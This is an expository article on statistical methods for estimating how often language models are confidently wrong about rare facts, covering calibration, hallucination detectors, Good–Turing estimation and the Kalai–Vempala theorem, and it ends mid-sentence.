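# Estimating how often a language model is confidently wrong about rare facts

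## Confident errors and why they are hard to count

A large language model writes text by predicting one word after another, using patterns from the very large body of text it was trained on. Many of its answers to factual questions are right, but when one is wrong, the wording often gives no hint of it. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. A real expansion, shown in a diagram in the paper, is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT's reply did begin by saying that the letters can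 mean different things in different contexts, but that casts no doubt on the expansion that followed.

A confident error is a false answer given without a hedge. Many researchers call this a hallucination, though they use that word loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. A published hallucination rate may therefore measure something other than confident errors.

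### Signalled, caught and uncaught errors

Some wrong answers carry their own warning, such as "I'm not sure, but". Others come as flat statements, and a separate check flags them before anyone relies on them. The rest get past both. These uncaught errors are the quantity to estimate, and their share of all answers is a product:

uncaught errors = e × u × (1 − d)

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, u is the share of wrong answers that have no hedge, and d is the share of those unhedged wrong answers that the check flags.

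Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured e and u for five open-weight models. They asked 142 factual questions in full, and again with the main subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". On the full questions, the models were wrong 39.1% of the time (e), and 77.7% of those wrong answers carried no hedge (u), which gives about 30 unhedged errors per 100 answers. That rate is far too high to apply to everyday use, because the questions were hard and partly specialist and the models ran with their reasoning turned down or off. The more useful finding is that hedging was a weak sign of error. Across both versions of the questions, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%.

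The factor d is the detection rate for confident errors, which can differ from the rate for all wrong answers. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two models and found that the detection methods among them flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. Suppose a test contains 50 hedged errors and 50 confident ones, and a check flags 45 of the hedged errors and 25 of the confident ones. The overall detection rate is 70%, but d is 50%.

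### Confidence, calibration and detection

*Confidence* can refer to the wording of an answer, a number the model gives on request ("90% sure"), or a figure computed from the model's word probabilities or from repeated answers. These measures can disagree, and none reliably indicates whether an answer is true. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compares the numbers that models from several companies give for their right and wrong answers. Wrong answers usually get lower numbers than right ones, but the numbers are often still high, and in one DeepSeek configuration the averages for right and wrong answers are nearly equal.

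*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A calibrated model still makes confident errors, because one in ten of its answers at 90% confidence is wrong. Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration on rare facts. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. It is right on 95% of the 900 answers about common facts and 45% of the 100 about rare facts. In total, 855 + 45 = 900 answers are right, which matches the stated 90%, even though 55% of the answers about rare facts are wrong.

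*Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Whether abstaining scores better than answering on average depends on the grading. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L and an abstention scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that the great majority of popular benchmarks use this kind of grading.

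A *detector* is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known detector that collects several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and treats disagreement as a sign that the model may be wrong. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one.

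To act on such scores, someone has to set a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the detector flags 70 of those along with 90 of the 900 right ones. Its *detection rate* is 70% and its *false alarm rate*, the share of right answers flagged, is 10%. The detector misses 30 errors, and more than half of its 160 flags are on right answers. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

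*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded reach 0.56. The detector of Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, so it ranked the wrong answer as more suspect in about four out of five such pairs. Two detectors with the same AUROC can miss quite different shares of errors at the threshold someone actually uses. AUROC also averages over kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that all four types of detector they tried did much worse on errors that a model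 repeats every time.

### Unknown unknowns, and why finding them is not counting them

The search for confident mistakes is older than chatbots. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) borrowed the phrase "unknown unknowns" from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, to describe cases where a model is confident but wrong. Their example was a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, which a firm might use to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is right about 95% of pages of each kind, it mistakes a hateful page for a harmless one only about once in every 20,000 pages. A reviewer reading pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one such mistake, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful.

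The researchers paid people to look for pages that the hate-speech classifier got wrong, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. The classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that participants submitted, compared with 9% of cases in the usual check, a sample spread evenly over confidence levels. It had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that participants found. Neither the 27% nor the 9% is an error rate for the web, because the first depends on how well participants chose their pages and the second comes from a sample that deliberately over-represents doubtful cases.

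In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated part of the search for confident errors. They imagine an image classifier whose training photographs show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour alone and confidently label a white dog a cat. For their experiment, they trained classifiers on black dogs and on cats of any colour but black. Their program grouped the images that a classifier had confidently labelled "cat" and requested the true labels of a few from each group. It could request only a limited number of labels, so it requested more from the groups where it found errors. It sampled often from a group of brown dogs and seldom from the white cats.

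The method works because such errors occur in clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that no search would beat a random one unless some visible feature linked the errors. This makes the method less suited to rare facts. Misclassified white dogs share a coat color, but one wrong date of birth does not show which other dates are wrong, and Kalai and colleagues treat birthdays as facts with no pattern to learn. A search could still show that a model tends to get the birthdays of obscure people wrong as a group.

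A more basic objection to estimating a frequency from a search is that some errors are expected at any confidence below 100%. Maurer and Bennette (2018) first raised it in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, and Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) developed it in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. Earlier searches, including that of Lakkaraju and colleagues, counted any mistake above 65% confidence as a discovery. But fifty predictions at 80% confidence should contain ten mistakes, so if a search finds ten, we learn nothing about the model beyond what its confidence already implied. Bennette and colleagues therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected, which is the sum of (1 − confidence) over the cases checked. A ratio of 1 means the search found no more errors than expected.

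Bennette and colleagues ran each search 1,000 times with 50 labels per run. The earlier searches scored close to 1 on cats and dogs and on pictures of footwear. They scored nearly 2 on photographs of faces, but that classifier had been trained on colour pictures and tested on grey ones, and was badly overconfident throughout. The new search picks out images whose label flips after an unusually small change to the pixels. On cats and dogs, it found four times the expected number of errors in its first 20 labels, although that classifier was hardly overconfident overall. A search can therefore find many errors even when errors are rare in the population. Only a random sample gives their frequency, and the hate-speech arithmetic shows how large that sample must be when errors are rare.

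### Three populations and three meanings of "rare"

A random sample has to come from somewhere, and for a language model there are three candidates.

| What one samples | What "rare" then means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The training text | The fact appears there once or a few times | A date of death that a single obituary printed |
| The model's outputs | The answer turns up in few of many repeated runs | One expansion of PGGB among dozens of different ones |
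| Users' questions | Few people ask for the fact | The load limit of one particular lift |

A fact can be rare in the training text but common in users' questions or the model's outputs, or the reverse. A date from an obituary may draw thousands of questions in the week when the family is in the news. A village bus timetable may appear on hundreds of web pages without anyone asking a chatbot about it. If a model gives the same wrong date in all twenty runs, that answer is common among its outputs even if the training text contains little evidence about the date.

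An error rate from one population applies to another only if we make a further assumption about how the two are related. The same is true of the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much is missing from the sample. It can be applied to facts in text, answers or questions, and estimates a different quantity for each. Kalai and colleagues apply it to training text.

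Anyone can sample a public model's outputs, but few outsiders can inspect a commercial model's training text, and companies keep most records of users' questions to themselves. Some large collections of real questions do exist. Sadi and colleagues cite a study of 369,837 questions, which found that hallucination was more common when a question lacked information.

### Why rare facts escape oversight

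Test sets contain few rare facts. If 20 questions in a test of 1,000 are about rare facts and a model gets five of them confidently wrong, the best estimate of its confident error rate on such questions is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Writing more questions is laborious because someone has to establish each answer. Farquhar and colleagues tested their detector on 150 claims about 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online, and labelled each claim true or false by hand.

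Few readers can check an answer about a rare fact, and a mistake is seldom obvious. Attenberg and colleagues contrast hate speech with credit-card fraud. A cardholder complains about a false charge, so the bank eventually learns of its error, but a firm that labels a hateful page harmless may never learn of its mistake. A wrong date of death for a minor official is more like the hateful page. Confident errors are even harder to find when people review only the cases the system is unsure about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual arrangement for photographs, in which a person checks an image only if the system is unsure whether it shows a cat.

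Human checkers also make errors, and agreement between them can hide those errors. In a study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the factual answers that both scored. But both had marked as wrong all 19 replies in that overlap that only asked for missing information, which the rules counted as abstentions. An audit of the whole set changed 247 labels. Raters can share a misreading even with an answer key, and there is less protection against this when only a few specialists know the answer.

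A rare fact is not necessarily important. Most obscure birthdays matter to almost nobody, while hate speech is also rare but harmful to miss. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less damage than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A plain count of confident errors gives those two mistakes equal weight, and weighting them by harm requires separate information about how much damage each one does.

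## Butterflies and Shakespeare's vocabulary: estimating what a sample has missed

Any sample of facts, answers or questions leaves out part of the population it came from. Long before language models, statisticians worked out how to estimate the size of the missing part from the sample itself. Their methods need only the number of items that appeared once, the number that appeared twice, and so on.

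### The butterfly table and the missing words

Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give his counts:

| Times caught | Number of species |
|---|---|
| 1 | 118 |
| 2 | 74 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 20 |
| 8 | 19 |
| 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 |
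| 11 | 12 |
| 12 | 14 |
| 13 | 6 |
| 14 | 12 |
| 15 | 6 |

Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he went back for another two years. The answer seems to depend on how many species he had not yet caught, which the table doesn't show, but Fisher found a way to answer. In 1956 I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin improved on his method with a simple rule, adding and subtracting the rows in turn: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75 new species.

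Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, similarly asked how many words Shakespeare knew beyond those in his known works. He used 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear only once and 4,343 twice. Futility Closet's *What Needs More Words?* (2019) summarizes the results. The known works total 884,647 words, and a newly discovered set of the same length should contain about 11,460 different words that are not in the known works, with an expected error of less than 150. Efron and Thisted could give only a minimum for all the words he knew but never used, which was at least 35,000.

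### Why items seen once point to items not seen

A *singleton* is an item that appears exactly once in a sample. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next draw is something absent from the sample so far. The Good–Turing estimate connects them:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / N

Here f₁ is the number of singletons and N is the number of draws. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to the two men's codebreaking work in the Second World War.

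A toy sample from Orlitsky and colleagues, the seven letters of the word *bananas*, illustrates the reasoning. If we set one letter aside and look for it among the other six, we find every a and every n, but not the b or the s, which are the two singletons. In any sample, a draw is new to the others exactly when it is a singleton, so the share of such draws is f₁/N. If all draws are independent and come from the same population, the one set aside is no different from a fresh draw, so the share of singletons estimates the chance that a fresh draw is new.

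The estimate is slightly biased because each set-aside draw is compared with N − 1 others, while the next real draw is compared with all N. An item with probability p appears exactly once in N draws with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Summing this over all items and dividing by N gives the average value of the estimate, the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1). The average missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^N, since an unseen item has to be absent from all N draws. The corresponding terms in the two sums differ by a factor of (1 − p), which is close to 1 for rare items. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites a limit of 2/(N + 1) on this bias, or 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 draws.

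Raw frequencies do much worse. Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni, in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator*, describe an extreme case where N draws produce N different items. Raw frequencies give each of those items a probability of 1/N and leave none for unseen items, although the next draw is very likely to be new. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass in this case is 100%.

The estimated chance that the next draw will be new is the number of singletons divided by the number of draws, not by the number of different items. Using the wrong divisor can cause a serious error. Singletons make up 46% of Shakespeare's different words, but the chance that his next word would be new is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%, because most of the words in any play are common ones.

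Suppose someone draws 1,000 questions at random from a chatbot's records and finds that 180 subjects come up once, 60 twice and 25 three times. The other 625 questions are about subjects that come up four times or more. The estimated missing mass is 180/1,000, so the next question has about an 18% chance of being on a subject that isn't in the sample. Kalai and colleagues apply the same calculation to facts that appear once in training text.

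### Predicting a further sample

The rule that gave Corbet his 75 species is a special case of the Good–Toulmin series. For a further sample t times as large as the first:

new items ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − t⁴·f₄ + …

where f₂ is the number of items seen twice, and so on. To see where it comes from, take an item that turns up λ times on average in a sample of the original size. The chance that the first sample misses it is about e^(−λ), and the chance that the second sample catches it is 1 − e^(−tλ). An item counts as a new discovery if both things happen, so we multiply the two. Written out as a series, the second factor is tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …, and multiplying by e^(−λ) turns these terms into familiar quantities, because e^(−λ)·λ^i/i! is the chance of seeing the item exactly i times. The product is thus t times the chance of seeing it once, minus t² times the chance of seeing it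 twice, and so on. Summing over all items, and putting the observed counts in place of the expected ones, gives the formula.

The first term is the Good–Turing rate multiplied by the number of further draws. It is too high by itself because an item is new only the first time it appears, and the later terms correct for this. For the next 1,000 chatbot questions, t is 1 and the first three terms give 180 − 60 + 25 = 145 new subjects. This is approximate because a fourth term would subtract the number of subjects seen four times, a fifth would add the number seen five times, and so on. For *bananas*, the full series gives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Orlitsky and colleagues pair it with *sonatas*, which contains exactly two new letters.

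Above t = 1 the series becomes unreliable. With t = 2, the weights double at each step, so a single subject that came up ten times subtracts 1,024 from the prediction, and one that came up eleven times adds 2,048. Whether a popular subject appeared ten times or eleven is mostly luck and has almost no bearing on how many rare subjects remain. Orlitsky and colleagues note that the series is still right on average, but its predictions vary enormously around that average. Cutting the series short does not solve the problem. They prove that, for any cut-off and any sample size, there is some population for which the typical error is at least a certain fraction of the number of further draws, where the fraction depends only on t.

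Their repair averages over many cut-offs. The errors from successive cut-offs tend to alternate between too high and too low, so averaging cancels much of the error. This means multiplying the i-th term by a weight, the probability that a randomly chosen cut-off is i or later. Efron and Thisted had already used one such set of weights, without proving that it worked. In the version with the strongest guarantee, the cut-off is the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 2/(t + 2), where k is ½·log₃(Nt²/(t − 1)), rounded up.

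For 1,000 questions and t = 2, that means four tosses of a fair coin. The first four terms get weights of 15/16, 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16, and later terms get zero. The predicted number of new subjects in the next 2,000 questions is 337.5 − 165 + 62.5 − f₄, or 235 − f₄, where f₄ is the number of subjects that came up four times. If f₄ is 15, the prediction is 220. Without the weights, the first three terms give 320 and the fourth lowers the total to 80. A method called KnowSum applies the smoothed estimator to the answers of language models.

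Orlitsky and colleagues show that, for a fixed tolerance, the largest workable t is proportional to log N, and that no estimator can do better on every population. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of a million is 13.8, so increasing N from 1,000 to a million only doubles the largest workable t. They measure error relative to the number of further draws, so an error within the tolerance can still be large compared with the prediction. An error of 5% of 2,000 further questions is 100 subjects, nearly half of the 220 predicted above.

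The estimator did well on real text. *Hamlet* has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them different, and a random 20% of the play was enough to estimate the number of different words accurately. The results were similar when the sample was the opening stretch of the play instead of a random selection.

### How many unseen items there are

An unlimited further sample would eventually include everything. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, warns against confusing how much there is to discover with how much a given search will discover. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, for example, officials knew the number of victims from other records, but forensic scientists still had to predict how many of them the recovered remains would represent.

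Counts alone cannot put a ceiling on the total. There could always be a vast number of further items, each so improbable that no realistic sample would contain it. They do give a floor, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

unseen items ≥ f₁² / (2·f₂)

If every item is equally likely and turns up λ times on average, the number seen once is about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is about λ/2 times the number seen once. Eliminating λ gives the formula for the number of unseen items, f₁²/(2f₂). If some items are rarer than others, the number unseen can only be larger, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. These relations hold on average, so the lower bound calculated from any one sample is itself an estimate.

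The formula gives 180²/(2 × 60) = 270 unseen subjects for the chatbot questions. It gives 94 unseen species for Corbet's butterflies, which fits with a prediction of 75 in the next two years. For Shakespeare it gives about 23,800 unseen words, well below the minimum of 35,000 that Efron and Thisted got by using more of the counts.

The missing mass doesn't determine the number of unseen subjects. If 270 unseen subjects together account for 18% of questions, each comes up about once in 1,500 questions on average. If there are 27,000 of them, each comes up about once in 150,000. The chance that the next question is on an unseen subject is 18% in both cases, but a test of every unseen subject would have to cover 100 times as many in the second case.

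### How precise the estimate is

Kalai and colleagues rely on a guarantee that holds for any population, as long as the draws are independent. With probability at least 1 − γ,

|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N)

where M is the true missing mass and GT is the Good–Turing estimate. For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is 4.38. With N = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.001 + 2.42 × 0.0662, or about 0.161. The guarantee therefore allows 16 percentage points either way, and an estimate of 18% could mean anything from 2% to 34%.

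The usual error is much smaller than that. Skorski calculated that the largest possible mean squared error of the estimate is about 0.608/N. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points at N = 1,000, in the population where the estimate does worst.

| Draws | Margin in the 95% guarantee | Typical error, least favourable population |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.1 points | 2.5 points |
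| 10,000 | 5.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 100,000 | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

Skorski also gives a formula for the typical error, based on the expected numbers of items seen once and twice. Substituting the observed counts, 180 and 60, gives a typical error of about 1.6 points, and doubling that gives a rough 95% range of 15% to 21%. This range relies on an approximation, whereas the guarantee's wider margin is proven. The wider margin makes almost no difference in a proof about a very large training set. For a sample of 1,000 questions, the rough range is more sensible because the wider margin makes the estimate nearly useless.

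### What newer estimators improve

The gains are modest for the missing mass itself. Lee and Böhme show that the Good–Turing estimate is essentially the first term of a longer expression that uses all the counts. Including every term removes nearly all the bias, but the estimates then vary too much to be practical. So they wrote a program that tries many rearrangements of the expression and keeps the one with the smallest estimated error for a given sample. When there were at least as many draws as kinds of item, the chosen version beat Good–Turing in over 96% of runs, and its mean squared error was roughly 80% as large. That cuts the typical error by about a tenth, the same as collecting 25% more data.

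There is also little room to improve on the Good–Toulmin series when the further sample is no larger than the first. Eriksson proves that the series' worst-case mean squared error is already within a factor of two of the smallest any estimator could reach. Eriksson also supplies a proven margin of error, which the series had lacked. When t is 1, the variance of the prediction error is approximately the predicted number of new species plus the number of species that went into the sum. Corbet's table has 435 species, so the variance is about 75 + 435 = 510 and the standard deviation about 23. This gives a 95% range of roughly 31 to 119 new species for his second trip.

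For larger t, *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), by Yury Polyanskiy and Yihong Wu, establishes how fast the error of the best possible estimator shrinks as the sample grows. Their own estimator comes close to that rate, but Eriksson found its guarantees too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes, and instead used a computer to choose weights that minimize the worst-case error. Eriksson then simulated samples of about 1,000 draws from eight distributions and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the truth. At t = 2, intervals around the new estimator did so 94.5% to 95.5% of the time. Intervals around the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimate did so only 48% of the time on American surnames, and never at t = 5. The new estimator had one bad result, 78% at t = 5 on a population of 5,000 equally likely items.

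Going beyond the log N limit requires an assumption about the part of the population that nobody has seen, usually that it follows a power law, in which the number of items rises in a regular way as their probability falls. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021), by Stefano Favaro and Zacharie Naulet, makes this assumption, and Eriksson offers a simpler version. If the sample contains S different items, the predicted number of new ones is S·((1 + t)^(f₁/S) − 1). For a second Shakespeare canon, the formula gives about 11,700 new words, close to the 11,460 from the older method. But word frequencies are known to follow a power law, and on Eriksson's other data neither kind of estimator was consistently better. Nobody has shown that questions to chatbots follow a power law closely enough to rely on it.

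### When the assumptions fail

All of these results, including the guarantee, assume that draws are independent. Eriksson doubts this even for butterflies, because members of a species cluster together and a trapper may catch several on the same day. Chatbot users also ask questions in bursts. Suppose the 1,000 questions came from 250 conversations, each with four questions about a single subject. No subject would then appear exactly once, and the estimated missing mass would be zero, even if every conversation was about a different subject. Treating each conversation as one draw, and counting each subject once per conversation, fixes this. When one draw can bring in several subjects, the predictions still work, but the errors can be much larger. Eriksson says finding a satisfactory margin of error for strongly dependent data remains an open problem.

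The population also has to stay the same. A sample from a quiet month is little help in predicting what people will ask about after an election or an earthquake. Eriksson tested several estimators on messages from a social network, once in their true order and once shuffled. The results looked completely different, and good predictions on the shuffled messages did not carry over to the real sequence. A simple check is to keep the records in the order they arrived, use the first half to predict the second, and compare the prediction with what happened.

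The easiest assumption to overlook is that someone can tell when two items are the same. Efron and Thisted counted each distinct arrangement of letters as a word, so "love" and "loves" are two words, but "bear" is one word despite its two meanings. For names and facts, this choice can change the estimates a great deal. Suppose that 40 of the 180 singleton subjects are really 20 people, each listed under two spellings. Merging the spellings leaves 140 singletons and 80 subjects seen twice. The estimated missing mass falls from 18% to 14%, the three-term prediction for the next 1,000 questions falls from 145 to 85, and Chao's floor falls from 270 to about 120. The opposite mistake, treating two people with the same name as one, usually makes the estimate of what is missing too small.

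### Unseen does not mean wrong

The counts contain no information about the model's answers. They would be the same whether the model got all 180 singleton questions right or all of them wrong. An 18% missing mass means that 18% of future questions are likely to be on subjects outside the sample, and the model may know many of those subjects well. If it makes confident errors on 5% of those questions, they add about one confident error per 100 questions overall, compared with about 11 if the rate is 60%.

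Narrowing that range requires grading the model's answers. The singletons are the natural place to start because each is a question about a subject that the rest of the sample lacks, which is also why they can be used to estimate the missing mass. If the model gave confidently wrong answers to 45 of the 180, then about 45 in 1,000 future questions would be on an unseen subject and get a confidently wrong answer. But someone would first have to establish the right answers to 180 questions about obscure subjects.

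## The theorem that ties false answers to facts seen once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a well-calibrated *base model* must produce false statements of certain kinds at about the singleton rate or higher, even if its training text contains no errors. A base model is one that has been through only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers then put it through *post-training*, which turns it into a chatbot and is partly meant to reduce its errors.

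### Statements, facts and a training sample

Their opening example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People write such sentences all the time, so a program that predicts text should give them a fair share of its probability. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program makes up a whole sentence like this, with a name, a place and a day, the sentence is almost certainly false.

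The proof takes place in a simplified world with four assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one statement, and the training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes.
- The source contains only true statements, and every true statement has some chance of appearing in it.
- Of all the plausible statements someone could make, far more are false than true.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected frequency in the source.

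There are also no questions in this world. The model simply generates statements.

The first two assumptions mostly favour the language model, since real training text contains mistakes and goes out of date. Kalai and Vempala concede that real conditions could also be easier in some ways than those they assume. For instance, having several facts in one document might make errors less likely.

The fourth assumption matters most. It limits the theorem to *arbitrary facts*, which no rule predicts. One example is what a stranger had for lunch, which nothing in the training data reveals. The theorem doesn't cover an inequality such as 17 < 252,395, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it.

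### The floor

With probability at least 1 − γ,

false statements ≥ f₁/N − miscalibration − (3/γ)·(T/F) − √(6·ln(6/γ)/N)

The left-hand side is the share of generated statements that are false. On the right, f₁/N is the singleton rate of the training data, and T and F are the numbers of true and false statements that someone could plausibly make.

Suppose the training data consists of 10,000 documents about lunches, and 5,000 lunches appear exactly once, so the singleton rate is 50%. Suppose also that there are 100,000 true lunches and 10 billion false but plausible ones. For 99% confidence, γ is 0.01, so the third term is 0.3 percentage points and the last is 6.2 points. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 43.5% of the lunches it describes never happened. In real training data N is huge, so the last term nearly vanishes and the lower bound is close to the singleton rate minus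 the miscalibration.

The same proof gives a separate floor for each type of fact. A model could have a floor of 50% for lunches and zero for capital cities, so one singleton rate for all its training data would be of little use.

### Why calibration forces the errors

The theorem defines calibration by grouping together all the statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the statements' average probability in the source. So if a group contains 1,000 statements, each with a probability of 0.01%, together they should make up 10% of fresh text from the source. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move for every group to match.

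In the lunch example, the argument has three steps:

1. A singleton rate of 50% means that about half of all new documents from the source would describe a lunch that is not in the training data.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to unseen lunches.
3. Only about one unseen lunch in 100,000 is true, and the model cannot tell which. However it divides that half among them, nearly all of it falls on false ones.

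The second step uses calibration. A model that only repeats its training documents never generates a falsehood, but it gives 100% of its probability to lunches that make up only half of fresh text. Its miscalibration is therefore 50%, and the floor drops to zero. A group may contain both seen and unseen lunches, so averaging within the group could shift probability from the unseen to the seen. The fourth assumption keeps that shift tiny because it spreads the missing probability evenly over an enormous number of unseen lunches.

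Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all ten billion lunches is perfectly calibrated, and almost everything it generates is false. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that errs no more often than the singleton rate. It memorizes the seen lunches and, the rest of the time, picks unseen ones at random. So nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models in general, although a particular model may err far more often.

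### When some unseen statements are more plausible than others

If someone eats at the same place every Tuesday, a model can make a good guess about next Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala allow for such habits with a factor r, which limits how much more probable the likeliest unseen statement can be than the average one. This factor multiplies the third term of the formula. In the lunch example, setting r to 100 raises that term from 0.3 to 30 percentage points and lowers the guaranteed floor from 43.5% to about 14%. Most of that drop comes from requiring 99% confidence. Even the likeliest unseen lunch would be true only about one time in 1,000, so nearly all of the model's guesses would still be wrong.

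A larger departure from the fourth assumption noticeably changes the result. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) that under the original assumptions a model has essentially no chance of generating a true statement it has not seen, which would rule out scientific discovery. They add candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle, such as a chemical formula that fits known patterns. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one discovery for each false candidate it generates. Suppose a model gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements, including 8 percentage points to these candidates. Then about 4 points fall on true statements and 16 on false ones, whereas under the original assumptions nearly all 20 would fall on false ones.

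Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training data with more singletons led to more discoveries. The singleton rate therefore overstates the errors that calibration requires in science, but hardly overstates them for dates of birth, because one date is about as plausible as another.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

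The later version of the theorem, which Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, covers chatbots that are asked questions and can decline to answer. It starts with the task of deciding whether a statement is valid, which is simpler than writing one. The statements are an equal mix of valid ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and false ones, drawn at random from all the plausible errors.

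Any language model can act as such a classifier. If there are E possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and to reject it otherwise. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and the probability that the source gives them.

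The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misclassify a statement:

- **Accepting a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the mix. The rule accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much.
- **Rejecting a valid statement.** Valid statements make up half the mix, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the share of the source that the rule wrongly rejects. If δ is small, the model gives at least about that much probability to rejected statements. The valid ones among them can absorb at most V/E in total, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest falls on errors.

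Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should make δ small. If the model gave accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions. Pretraining optimizes prediction, so it should already have made this simple correction. Someone with access to the model and its training data can estimate δ by comparing how often the probabilities of real and generated text exceed the threshold.

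This version covers more than arbitrary facts, because a classifier can fail for many reasons. One is that the model is too simple for the task. Older *trigram* models predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not use a "she" or "he" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". If the two openings are equally common, any trigram model gets at least half of these endings wrong, however much text it was trained on.

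### The birthday case

For arbitrary facts, the classifier fails because there is no pattern to learn. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 preprint, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

In the formal setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed list. The training data consists of N examples, each with a question and either the correct answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once. Theorem 3 of the *Nature* article, which is Theorem 2 in the preprint, states that with probability at least 99%,

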